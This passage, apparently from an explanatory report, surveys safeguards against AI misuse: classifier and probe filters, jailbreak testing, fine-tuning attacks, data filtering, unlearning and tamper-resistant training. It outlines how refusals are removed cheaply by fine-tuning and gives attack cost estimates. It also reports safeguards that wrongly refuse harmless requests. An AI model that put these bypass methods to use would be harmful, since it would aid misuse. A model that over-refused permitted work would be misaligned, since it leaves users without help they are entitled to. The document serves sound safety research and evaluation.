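| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
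| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The largest gain is the reduction in computation, which matters because a developer has to run the first stage on all of its traffic. The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found about four, so some of the difference could be luck.

Wrongful refusals are rare on average. During a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the newest system flagged one request in 2,000. The rate of wrongful refusals was at most that high, and presumably lower, since some of those requests presumably deserved a refusal. Scientists probably receive more than their share of wrongful refusals, because an earlier version of the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

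A test that concentrates on sensitive subjects gives a much higher figure. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and 4.7% of harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's newer safeguards stopped more misuse on this test, but they also wrongly refused almost five times as many harmless requests.

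Determined experts can still bypass these safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work for Anthropic, acknowledge that expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design that uses a small and a larger classifier, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, a month after the paper appeared, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

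Attacks now take more effort, at least for some models and some kinds of request. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. But in spring 2026 UK AISI needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

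### Fine-tuning services

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads example requests paired with answers, the provider trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version through the provider's interface without receiving the weights. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) lists ordinary reasons to do this, such as controlling the format of answers, improving performance on specialist tasks, or teaching a cheaper model some of what a larger one can do.

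Customers can also use a developer's fine-tuning service to remove a model's refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models therefore does not address the underlying weakness, which affects any model that customers can fine-tune. This is a fair point about refusal training, but the provider of a hosted model still controls the filters, the customer's account and the tuned version, which it can delete if something goes wrong.

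Providers usually begin by running classifiers over the uploaded examples and rejecting a dataset if too much of it looks harmful. They can also test the tuned model before the customer gets access, and check requests and answers once the customer starts using it.

Screening fine-tuning data does little to prevent accidental erosion of safeguards, because the harmless examples that cause it contain nothing for a classifier to flag. Testing the tuned model is better suited because it directly measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

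Deliberate misuse can also involve data that looks harmless. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks in which every training example and every later answer was harmless on its own, yet the customer still obtained dangerous knowledge. No filter that checks one sample at a time can reliably stop this, and stricter settings would mostly turn away honest customers.

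One response is to assess a fine-tuning job as a whole instead of judging each training example separately. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives an AI agent access to the dataset, the original model and the tuned version. The agent inspects the data, questions both models and assigns a risk level. It can look for patterns across many examples, or for changes in behaviour that no single example would reveal. The provider still has to decide what level of risk justifies rejecting a paying customer.

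Fine-tuning may also affect the probes that guard the model. OpenAI trains its probes separately for each model because patterns of internal activity differ between models, and further training can change those patterns. In the study of 138 fine-tuned models, a similar test still worked after training on harmless data. No one had fine-tuned those models to defeat the test, so the result may not hold for a deliberate attack.

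### What a regulator can check

A regulator can test a hosted model as the public uses it, with all its safeguards running, and test it again after a repair. CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has since promised government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Developers can also give testers more information than ordinary users get. OpenAI let private testers see which stage of its system had blocked an attempt, which helped them look for weak points more systematically.

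A regulator with the right powers could also ask for records that only the host can keep. These might include how many requests the filters blocked, how many of those were harmless, how many accounts the host suspended and how long it took to fix a known jailbreak. For a fine-tuning service, the regulator could examine the uploaded data and query the tuned model.

Even so, a test covers only the safeguards in place at the time, and the developer can change them soon afterwards. After UK AISI reported its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. UK AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, whereas the European Commission can demand access to a model under the AI Act.

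A regulator can examine a downloaded model's published weights, including any defences the developer built in to survive release, but it has no such records of how people use or change their copies. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the government's June order could have stopped further downloads from Anthropic but not the use of existing copies.

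## Safeguards built into the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguards that come with every copy are those built into the weights. Refusal training, the most common of these, is easy to remove. OpenAI retrained a copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss before publishing the model in August 2025, to see how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the retrained copy refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

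Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that go deeper than a tendency to refuse. Some try to produce a model that never learned the dangerous material, while others take a model that has learned it and train the model to resist revealing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact, so a little more fine-tuning can bring them back. If the model never had the knowledge, an attacker has to teach it, which takes more data and computation.

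### Filtering the training data

Training data filtering removes dangerous material from the data before training begins. A modern training set has hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read and too many for a powerful AI model to check at a reasonable cost. To remove text related to biological threats, O'Brien and colleagues ran a check that takes little computing power on every document, and a better check on whatever looked suspicious. Anthropic and OpenAI check live traffic in much the same way.

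The team began by having an AI model extract key terms from 24,453 documents close to the subject. The resulting blocklist had about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by EleutherAI, which worked on the project with UK AISI and the University of Oxford. A simple program then searched more than 400 million documents for those terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, about nine in ten. The rest went to a classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that estimated how likely each one was to contain the unwanted material. The team discarded every document that scored above a set threshold. The classifier stage used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

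The strictest version left out the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. This removed a lot of harmless biology text, but the team preferred removing too much to missing something.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The models had the same design but differed in whether and how strictly the team had filtered their training data. The team tested their knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. A known flaw of the test is that always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the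 options alone, and added a harder version that never shows the options together. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no overall loss of performance on unrelated subjects.

Next, the team tried to teach the missing material to the finished models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. After 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights, each usually based on a small batch of examples), the filtered models still substantially resisted learning it. The defences that the team had added to other copies after training could withstand less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

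Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores either, although it quickly undid the defences added later in training. A company that adapts a filtered model for ordinary work is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident, but it could still weaken the model's refusals.

Undoing the filter is cheaper than it sounds. Each of the longest attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text might be harder than paying for the computation, but they think it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

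Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous text that someone gives it. The team had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such information with a search tool could find it without the model, which limits how much the model adds. But human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their field, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

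A later-stage defence called circuit breaking did stop models from using the supplied text. It trains a model so that harmful material scrambles its internal activity. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking held up best across the attacks, but none withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, on the theory that a model trained on falsehoods would be even harder to retrain than one that lacked the information. This did not help, and it often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at guessing.

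### Weaker results at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic found a smaller effect when it filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained from scratch with and without this material. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, with no significant loss on harmless subjects. The unfiltered model was not far above chance, which left little room for a large drop. The study did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

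Choosing the filter was harder than the team expected. One classifier did best on a test set of AI-written documents, but a two-stage filter that included it slightly increased the model's harmful knowledge, probably because real documents differ from those in the test set.

OpenAI's result was weaker still. For gpt-oss, the company reused a filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut the data from several biology datasets by about half. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not reduced in the same way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They add that attackers may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology, either.

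The amount of material removed probably explains much of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues removed almost everything that touched on the subject, while OpenAI left half of some biology datasets in place, and a model may need to see a fact only a few times to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues also made a better-controlled comparison. They trained near-identical models with and without filtering, so they could attribute any gap to the filter, whereas OpenAI compared two separate products whose other differences could have hidden an effect. A more capable model may also work out some answers that a smaller one would have to remember.

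Casper and colleagues think that filtering is sensitive to such details, and that developers publish too little about what they removed to confirm this. In the studies they reviewed, filtering worked best when developers removed whole fields of science or engineering, and less well on narrow topics and general tendencies such as toxic language. They consider cybersecurity an open question because attack and defence skills overlap so much.

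### More precise filters and larger models

Discarding a whole document because a sentence or two is dangerous also discards its harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document in the training data. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. For the same reduction in medical ability, removing tokens reduced ability in biology less than removing documents did.

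Token filtering and document filtering both had more effect on larger models. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. With document filtering, the difference in computation was about 30 times.

Filtering could make a model harder to control, because a model that has no knowledge of a subject might not recognise when to refuse. Rathi and Radford found this problem with document filtering. After refusal training, the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and did not refuse other questions notably more often.

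It is uncertain whether these trends continue in models hundreds of times larger. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may learn more from each example, so a filter might have to catch more to have the same effect. Filters can also flag material they shouldn't. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of the target material, but at that setting only 44% of what it flags is target material.

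Some developers also filter the data for models that learn from biological sequences rather than text. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded certain viral genomes. Later fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the result shows that fine-tuning can recover some ability, but not how much protection the filter gave.

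### Modular training

Filtering sensitive material out of a model's training data withholds that knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers who need it. To offer one version to vetted biologists and another to the public, a developer would have to train two models. Modular training aims to produce both versions in a single run by storing sensitive knowledge in parts of the model that the developer can later delete.

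*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called GRAM, which researchers at AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Each layer of the model has a large shared core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, it uses the core and the virology module together to predict the text. Training always updates the module but updates the core only part of the time, so most of what is specific to virology ends up in the module. When the model trains on general text, it uses the core, sometimes with a random module, so that the core learns to perform well with or without the modules. After training, the developer can delete any module and keep the rest.

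The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module had almost the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. One training run produced five versions of the model with about a fifth of the computation that filtering would have needed. Deletion was about as effective as filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

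GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. The team removed the labels from half the training data, as might happen when a developer cannot classify everything. Without its module, the GRAM model then predicted the sensitive text only as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as an ordinary model at 85%. Once a module has started to specialise, it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from similar text, even unlabelled text.

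There is less evidence on durability. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens, a small fraction of the 300 million used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect that more tokens would recover some of it. Shilov and colleagues used more tokens to test an earlier method of the same kind, on a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Restoring its knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens, about the same as for a filtered model (85 to 92 million, depending on how strict the filter was). The method slowed general training by 6%. The two teams overlap and both have ties to Anthropic, so neither result is an independent check on the other.

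An open-weight developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users. It would have to remove the modules from the published files, because a module that is only switched off still contains the knowledge. The two versions would have different weights, unlike Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In July 2026, Anthropic cited the work as a possibly promising way to make open-weight models safer.

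No one has shown that the method works in a leading model. Roland and colleagues caution that larger models still know more about the deleted subject than smaller ones do, even though they lose more of that knowledge relative to an ordinary model of the same size. The team has not worked out how to combine the method with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic has not applied the method to any Claude model, and warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

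### Unlearning

A developer has to filter the data or build in modules before pre-training, so applying either method to an existing model means retraining it from scratch. Unlearning takes much less computation because it tries to remove knowledge from a finished model with a short period of extra training. In RMU, a widely used unlearning method, the developer trains the model so that dangerous text produces something close to random noise in its internal activity, while other text produces the same activity as before.

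Unlearning can work well until someone fine-tunes the model. In the Wikipedia experiment, RMU took 13 million tokens to undo, about a seventh as many as filtering. Rathi and Radford found a smaller difference for document filtering, which took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, while token filtering took 13 times as many. Filtering's tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* therefore doesn't hold in every experiment, although all three teams found filtering more durable. Roland and colleagues reversed most of the effect of another unlearning method with half a million tokens.

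Unlearned knowledge can return quickly, which suggests that unlearning mostly suppresses it and leaves much of it in the weights. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned a model that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method, its medical ability rose steeply almost at once, while models trained on filtered data improved gradually, as if learning the subject for the first time.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether suppression would last longer if it happened during pre-training. They removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

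| Method | 113 million weights | 521 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression during training made the largest model about 20 times harder to retrain than filtering alone did, and the advantage grew with model size. The amounts of retraining data are still small, since two million tokens is about 0.01% of the text the largest model saw in pre-training. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning well past two million tokens, the advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared. With suppression, the largest model also did slightly worse on biology and general questions than with document filtering alone.

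These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the studies used different endpoints. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers to questions.

### Training a model to resist modification

Tamper-resistant training makes the expected attack part of the training. The developer copies the model, modifies the copy as an attacker might, and measures how harmful it has become. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same modification would do less damage next time. Repeating this many times amounts to searching for the weights that minimise

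Eₐ[ H(a(θ)) ] + λ · C(θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights that the developer will publish, a for one simulated modification, such as a short run of harmful fine-tuning, and a(θ) for the resulting weights. H is a score for how harmful the modified model is, and Eₐ is the average of that score over the simulated modifications. C(θ) measures how much worse the published model has become at harmless tasks, and λ (lambda), which is zero or higher, sets how heavily C(θ) counts. If λ were zero, a model that could do nothing would be a perfect solution. If λ were very large, the developer would accept almost no loss of usefulness and would gain little protection.

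*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this objective with an extra term for refusing harmful requests. It surveys fifteen defences, some of which simulate a single step of harmful training and others several. Of the rest, which don't use a full simulation, some train the model to keep refusing when its weights or internal activity change slightly, and others try to remove the internal patterns that an attacker would build on.

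The objective covers only the modifications that the developer thought to simulate. Simulations have to be short, because the developer runs one in each round of training, and the objective does not control what happens after the last simulated step. An attacker can choose how long to train after the developer has committed to a defence and released the model.

Designers of such defences often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, however, the best methods last for around several hundred fine-tuning steps in outside tests, and attackers have consistently undone leading methods within dozens of steps. The gap between these figures may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because one step can use many examples. UK AISI writes that dozens of training examples can undo current methods within minutes.

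Casper and colleagues found that defences that survive several rounds of fine-tuning usually cause the model to lose a good deal of general knowledge and fluency. TAR, a well-known method that simulates several steps of an attack, is an example. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use it because it was expensive and delicate. Earlier tests had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

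Zloczower and colleagues tested defences against an attacker who trains for longer. They applied six defences, not including TAR, to four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples, going through the set three times. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the harshest setting for one model, Llama 3.1, the defended versions' harmfulness scores ended within 0.013 of the undefended version's.

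A defence can still be useful even if harmfulness rises, since the defended model could end up safer than an undefended one. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, but in most runs the defences only delayed the attack.

### Self-destructing models

Some researchers accept that a determined attacker will succeed in making a model harmful, so they try to build models that lose their general ability when trained to be harmful. The attacker is then left with a model that agrees to help but can't do so competently. In the formula above, the developer would replace H with a measure of how useful the modified model remains, and try to minimize it.

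CTRAP, one of three such methods in the survey, works almost exactly this way. The developer simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that, after that step, it answers ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. SEAM instead arranges the weights so that making the model better at harmful tasks also makes it worse at harmless ones. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that an attacker who tries to correct those answers also damages the model's ability to follow instructions.

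In the 72 runs by Zloczower and colleagues, every model defended with CTRAP or SDD ended up more harmful than at release. In several runs across the six defences, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell. An attacker who needs a competent assistant gains little from such a model, so tests of these methods have to measure both harmfulness and general ability.

A self-destructing model could also fail for legitimate users. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on toxicology reports, or a security firm that trains one on real attacks, might use data similar enough to harmful data to trigger the collapse. The designers try to avoid this by tying the collapse to clearly harmful examples, but harmful and legitimate data are no easier to tell apart here than they are for the classifiers on a hosted model.

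### Keeping part of the weights protected

All these defences leave every weight open to change. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, propose a release in which users can retrain most of the model but not a small part that is essential to its safety. During fine-tuning, an error signal normally travels backwards through the layers to determine how each should change. The protected part is a gate near the end of the model that lets through the signal from ordinary examples and blocks the signal from examples that resemble harmful ones the developer has collected. A second component cancels the gate's effect on normal answers, so the model behaves as before when nobody is training it.

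In Huang and colleagues' tests of the gate, harmful requests succeeded about as rarely after fine-tuning as before it, across six combinations of model and dataset. On one of the harder datasets, the gate was less able to block harmful examples without also blocking safe ones.

The assumed attacker was weak, however, with about 100 harmful examples and a single chip. Zloczower and colleagues used 90 times as many examples. Huang and colleagues also excluded any attack that deletes, bypasses or replaces the protected part, because they assumed it would require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Against an attacker who has all of the model's files, the protection depends mostly on that assumption. Their paper mentions freezing or encrypting the protected part, among other options, but does not claim to have a finished product that would keep it safe.

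A developer could protect part of a model better by not releasing it. In a split deployment, users run most of the layers on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest on a server. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and that nobody knows how the effort required grows with model size. Splitting a model also slows it down, because the two sides must communicate for every token. Locking a model to particular hardware would require specialised, secure machines. Encryption that lets a model run without revealing its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, while the larger version of gpt-oss has about 120 billion.

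Casper and colleagues discuss these arrangements as possible steps towards a full release, since users cannot run the whole model on their own. A split model would let the developer monitor use and withdraw access, but users would again depend on an outside server.

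## Measuring how long a safeguard lasts

Published figures for how long built-in defences last range from dozens of fine-tuning steps to 10,000. These figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because the evaluators used different attacks, measured different abilities and stopped at different points.

Makers of safes attach conditions to their claims about how long a safe can resist attack. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) suggests that claims about AI safeguards should have similar limits. Such a claim would have to specify the threat, the evaluator's budget, the harmful ability being tested, and how much usefulness the model may lose before the attack counts as a failure.

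### What a claim has to specify

The type of threat matters because a defence can help against accidents but do nothing against deliberate attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) scored models from 0 to 1 on how fully, specifically and convincingly they answered harmful requests. After harmless fine-tuning, models with one defence averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 without it. After deliberate attacks, both averaged 0.85. A company might find this defence worthwhile for protecting customers from accidents, but it would be wrong to advertise it as protection against misuse.

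A claim also has to specify whether the attacker can do anything besides fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activity while it runs, at much lower cost.

The harmful ability can be a willingness to answer or the knowledge needed to answer well. Testing for refusals shows little about a model that never learned the dangerous material, while a multiple-choice test measures knowledge but reveals little about whether the model refuses. Even tests of the same thing can disagree. Hossain and colleagues compared their main measure of harmful answers with three others and found correlations from 0.54 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

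Finally, an attack can damage a model's general abilities as well as its safeguards. In the same study, an attack that aimed only for the highest harmfulness score cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18% on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Such a model would be of little use to an attacker, so Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks after which a model lost no more than 10% of its original score on that test. When they relaxed the limit to 20%, they found more harmful versions.

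### Steps, tokens and dollars

Researchers state the attacker's budget in several units, and each leaves something out.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Separate items of training data | Their length, and how often the attacker reuses them |
| Steps | Adjustments of the weights | How much text goes into each adjustment |
| Tokens | The amount of text the model trains on | The size of the model |
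| Operations | The total computation | The quality of the data and settings |
| Money | The price of computing, and sometimes of data and labour | Changes in price over time |
| Skill or working time | Human effort | Help from AI, unless the test allows it |

The differences between these units can be large. Qi and colleagues estimated how much computation each of their attacks took. Attacks of 1,000 steps took between 4.4 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, almost a sixfold range. Going through 100 examples 25 times took about four times as much computation as going through 1,000 examples once. A developer could truthfully call the first a test with 100 examples, which would make it sound smaller than the second.

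An example shows how little computation a large number of steps can take. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a model with 7 billion weights for 10,000 steps, using 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, two to process the token and four to work out how the weight should change.

Tokens: 10,000 × 16 × 2,048 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸, or 330 million

Operations: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹

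Time: 1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 35,000 seconds, or about ten hours

The last line assumes one modern data-centre chip running at about 40% of its top speed. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the run would cost about $30.

The illustration is close in size to the longest attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models. Each of those attacks ran for 17 hours on two chips and would cost around $100 at the same price. That is more than in the illustration, but still very little for someone planning a serious attack.

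The cost rises if the attacker has to search for settings that work. Forty runs like the one in the illustration would cost about $1,200. A single run on a model with 700 billion weights, all active for every token, would take 100 times as much computation as the run in the illustration and cost about $3,000. It would also require many chips working together and someone who knows how to operate them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) argues that these demands limit the threat from the largest open-weight models mainly to well-resourced groups. (Z.AI is another name for Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models.) But it adds that a single modified copy can spread to many users, so only one group has to meet these demands.

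Data and expertise may cost more than computing, depending on the attacker's goal. A few dozen examples can be enough to remove refusals, but teaching a model a subject it doesn't know requires finding suitable text and judging its quality. OpenAI's team had this problem when it tried to make gpt-oss better at biology, and Wallace and colleagues write that building some of the datasets probably required more expertise than a novice has.

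AI could also reduce the expertise an attacker needs. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that if a model can help with the engineering, tamper resistance becomes mostly a matter of raising the attacker's costs. This applies more clearly to running the training than to choosing good data on a dangerous subject, where the attacker may not be able to tell whether the AI's advice is right. A test that measures the skill an attack requires therefore has to state which AI tools the attacker may use, and its result will become outdated as those tools improve.

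### How small changes reversed earlier results

In 2024, two new defences seemed a large advance. RepNoise scrambles a model's internal activity, much as RMU does. RepNoise's developers reported that a model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Their paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), presents TAR as the first method to prove robust in the tests it considers.

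Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google reran these tests that year on the developers' published models. For RepNoise, they used the original code, data and settings, but put the training examples in random order and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

TAR had a similar problem. Its developers reported that two of three attacks failed completely, and that the third raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test, to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The developers' figures were not false, since they fell within the range of the new results, but the developers had run each attack only once and that run favoured the defence.

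Other small changes affected the results. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training software with a widely used package, the attacks on both defences succeeded more consistently. A model protected with an early version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, no better than guessing, but over 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format. They had not fine-tuned the model, so the higher score showed that it still had much of the knowledge TAR was meant to remove.

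TAR's developers then released a second version without this weakness. Judged by WMDP-Bio alone, it was an improvement, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It solved 4.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the undefended model solved 74.4%.

Reporting an average can also hide failures. Only two of the 28 attacks on TAR used a technique that largely defeated it, so they had little effect on the average. An attacker would choose that technique, so Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result. They also recommend repeating each attack in different random orders, using well-tested software, and checking how the defence affects harmless abilities. RepNoise's evaluation had a further problem, because about three-quarters of the test questions also appeared in the data for training and attacking the model.

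The study covers only two defences, and Qi and colleagues accept that both may still make attacks harder in some cases. Later evaluators have adopted much of their advice, especially to try many settings and report the most harmful result.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI took a different approach when it tested gpt-oss by retraining it before release. It assumed that attackers could remove the model's refusals. The test covered biology and cybersecurity but not AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because the company judged that gpt-oss was not close to a high level of ability in that area.

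The imagined attacker has technical expertise, a seven-figure dollar budget for computing and the ability to collect specialist data, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI played this role using its own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for successful answers. It trained two copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible, one in biology with access to a web browser, and the other in cybersecurity using 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

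Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On OpenAI's biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

The extra cybersecurity training made little difference. The retrained copy did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain could have been due to chance, and it still scored below o3. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints from the testers. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which more training on hacking did not fix.

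The comparison with o3 helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights of gpt-oss. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. The most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could make was generally weaker than o3 and only slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology, so the company concluded that the release would add little risk.

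This is a sensible way to decide whether to release a model, because the durability of safeguards matters much less if the model is not dangerous without them. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try to restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not retrain the other companies' open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

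The conclusion also applies only to gpt-oss and the models available in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued. The developer of such a model could no longer rely on the model's lack of ability and would have to show that its safeguards last.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure how much of a model's apparent safety depends on safeguards that an attacker can remove. Their software tests a model as released, removes its safeguards and tests it again. For each version, it calculates

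D = A × R

where A is the share of questions that the model answers correctly on a test such as WMDP-Bio, and R is the share of openly dangerous requests that it agrees to answer. D stands for what they call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is D after removal minus D before.

The team applied this to five versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. After the team removed the safeguards, in one case by fine-tuning on 51 examples, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio hardly changed, so the safeguards had restricted the models' responses without removing the underlying knowledge.

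The gap grew with model size, mainly because accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. If both complied with 95% of requests, D would be 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. As released, most of the models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so testing only the released versions would not reveal the difference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with up to 72 billion weights, followed the same pattern.

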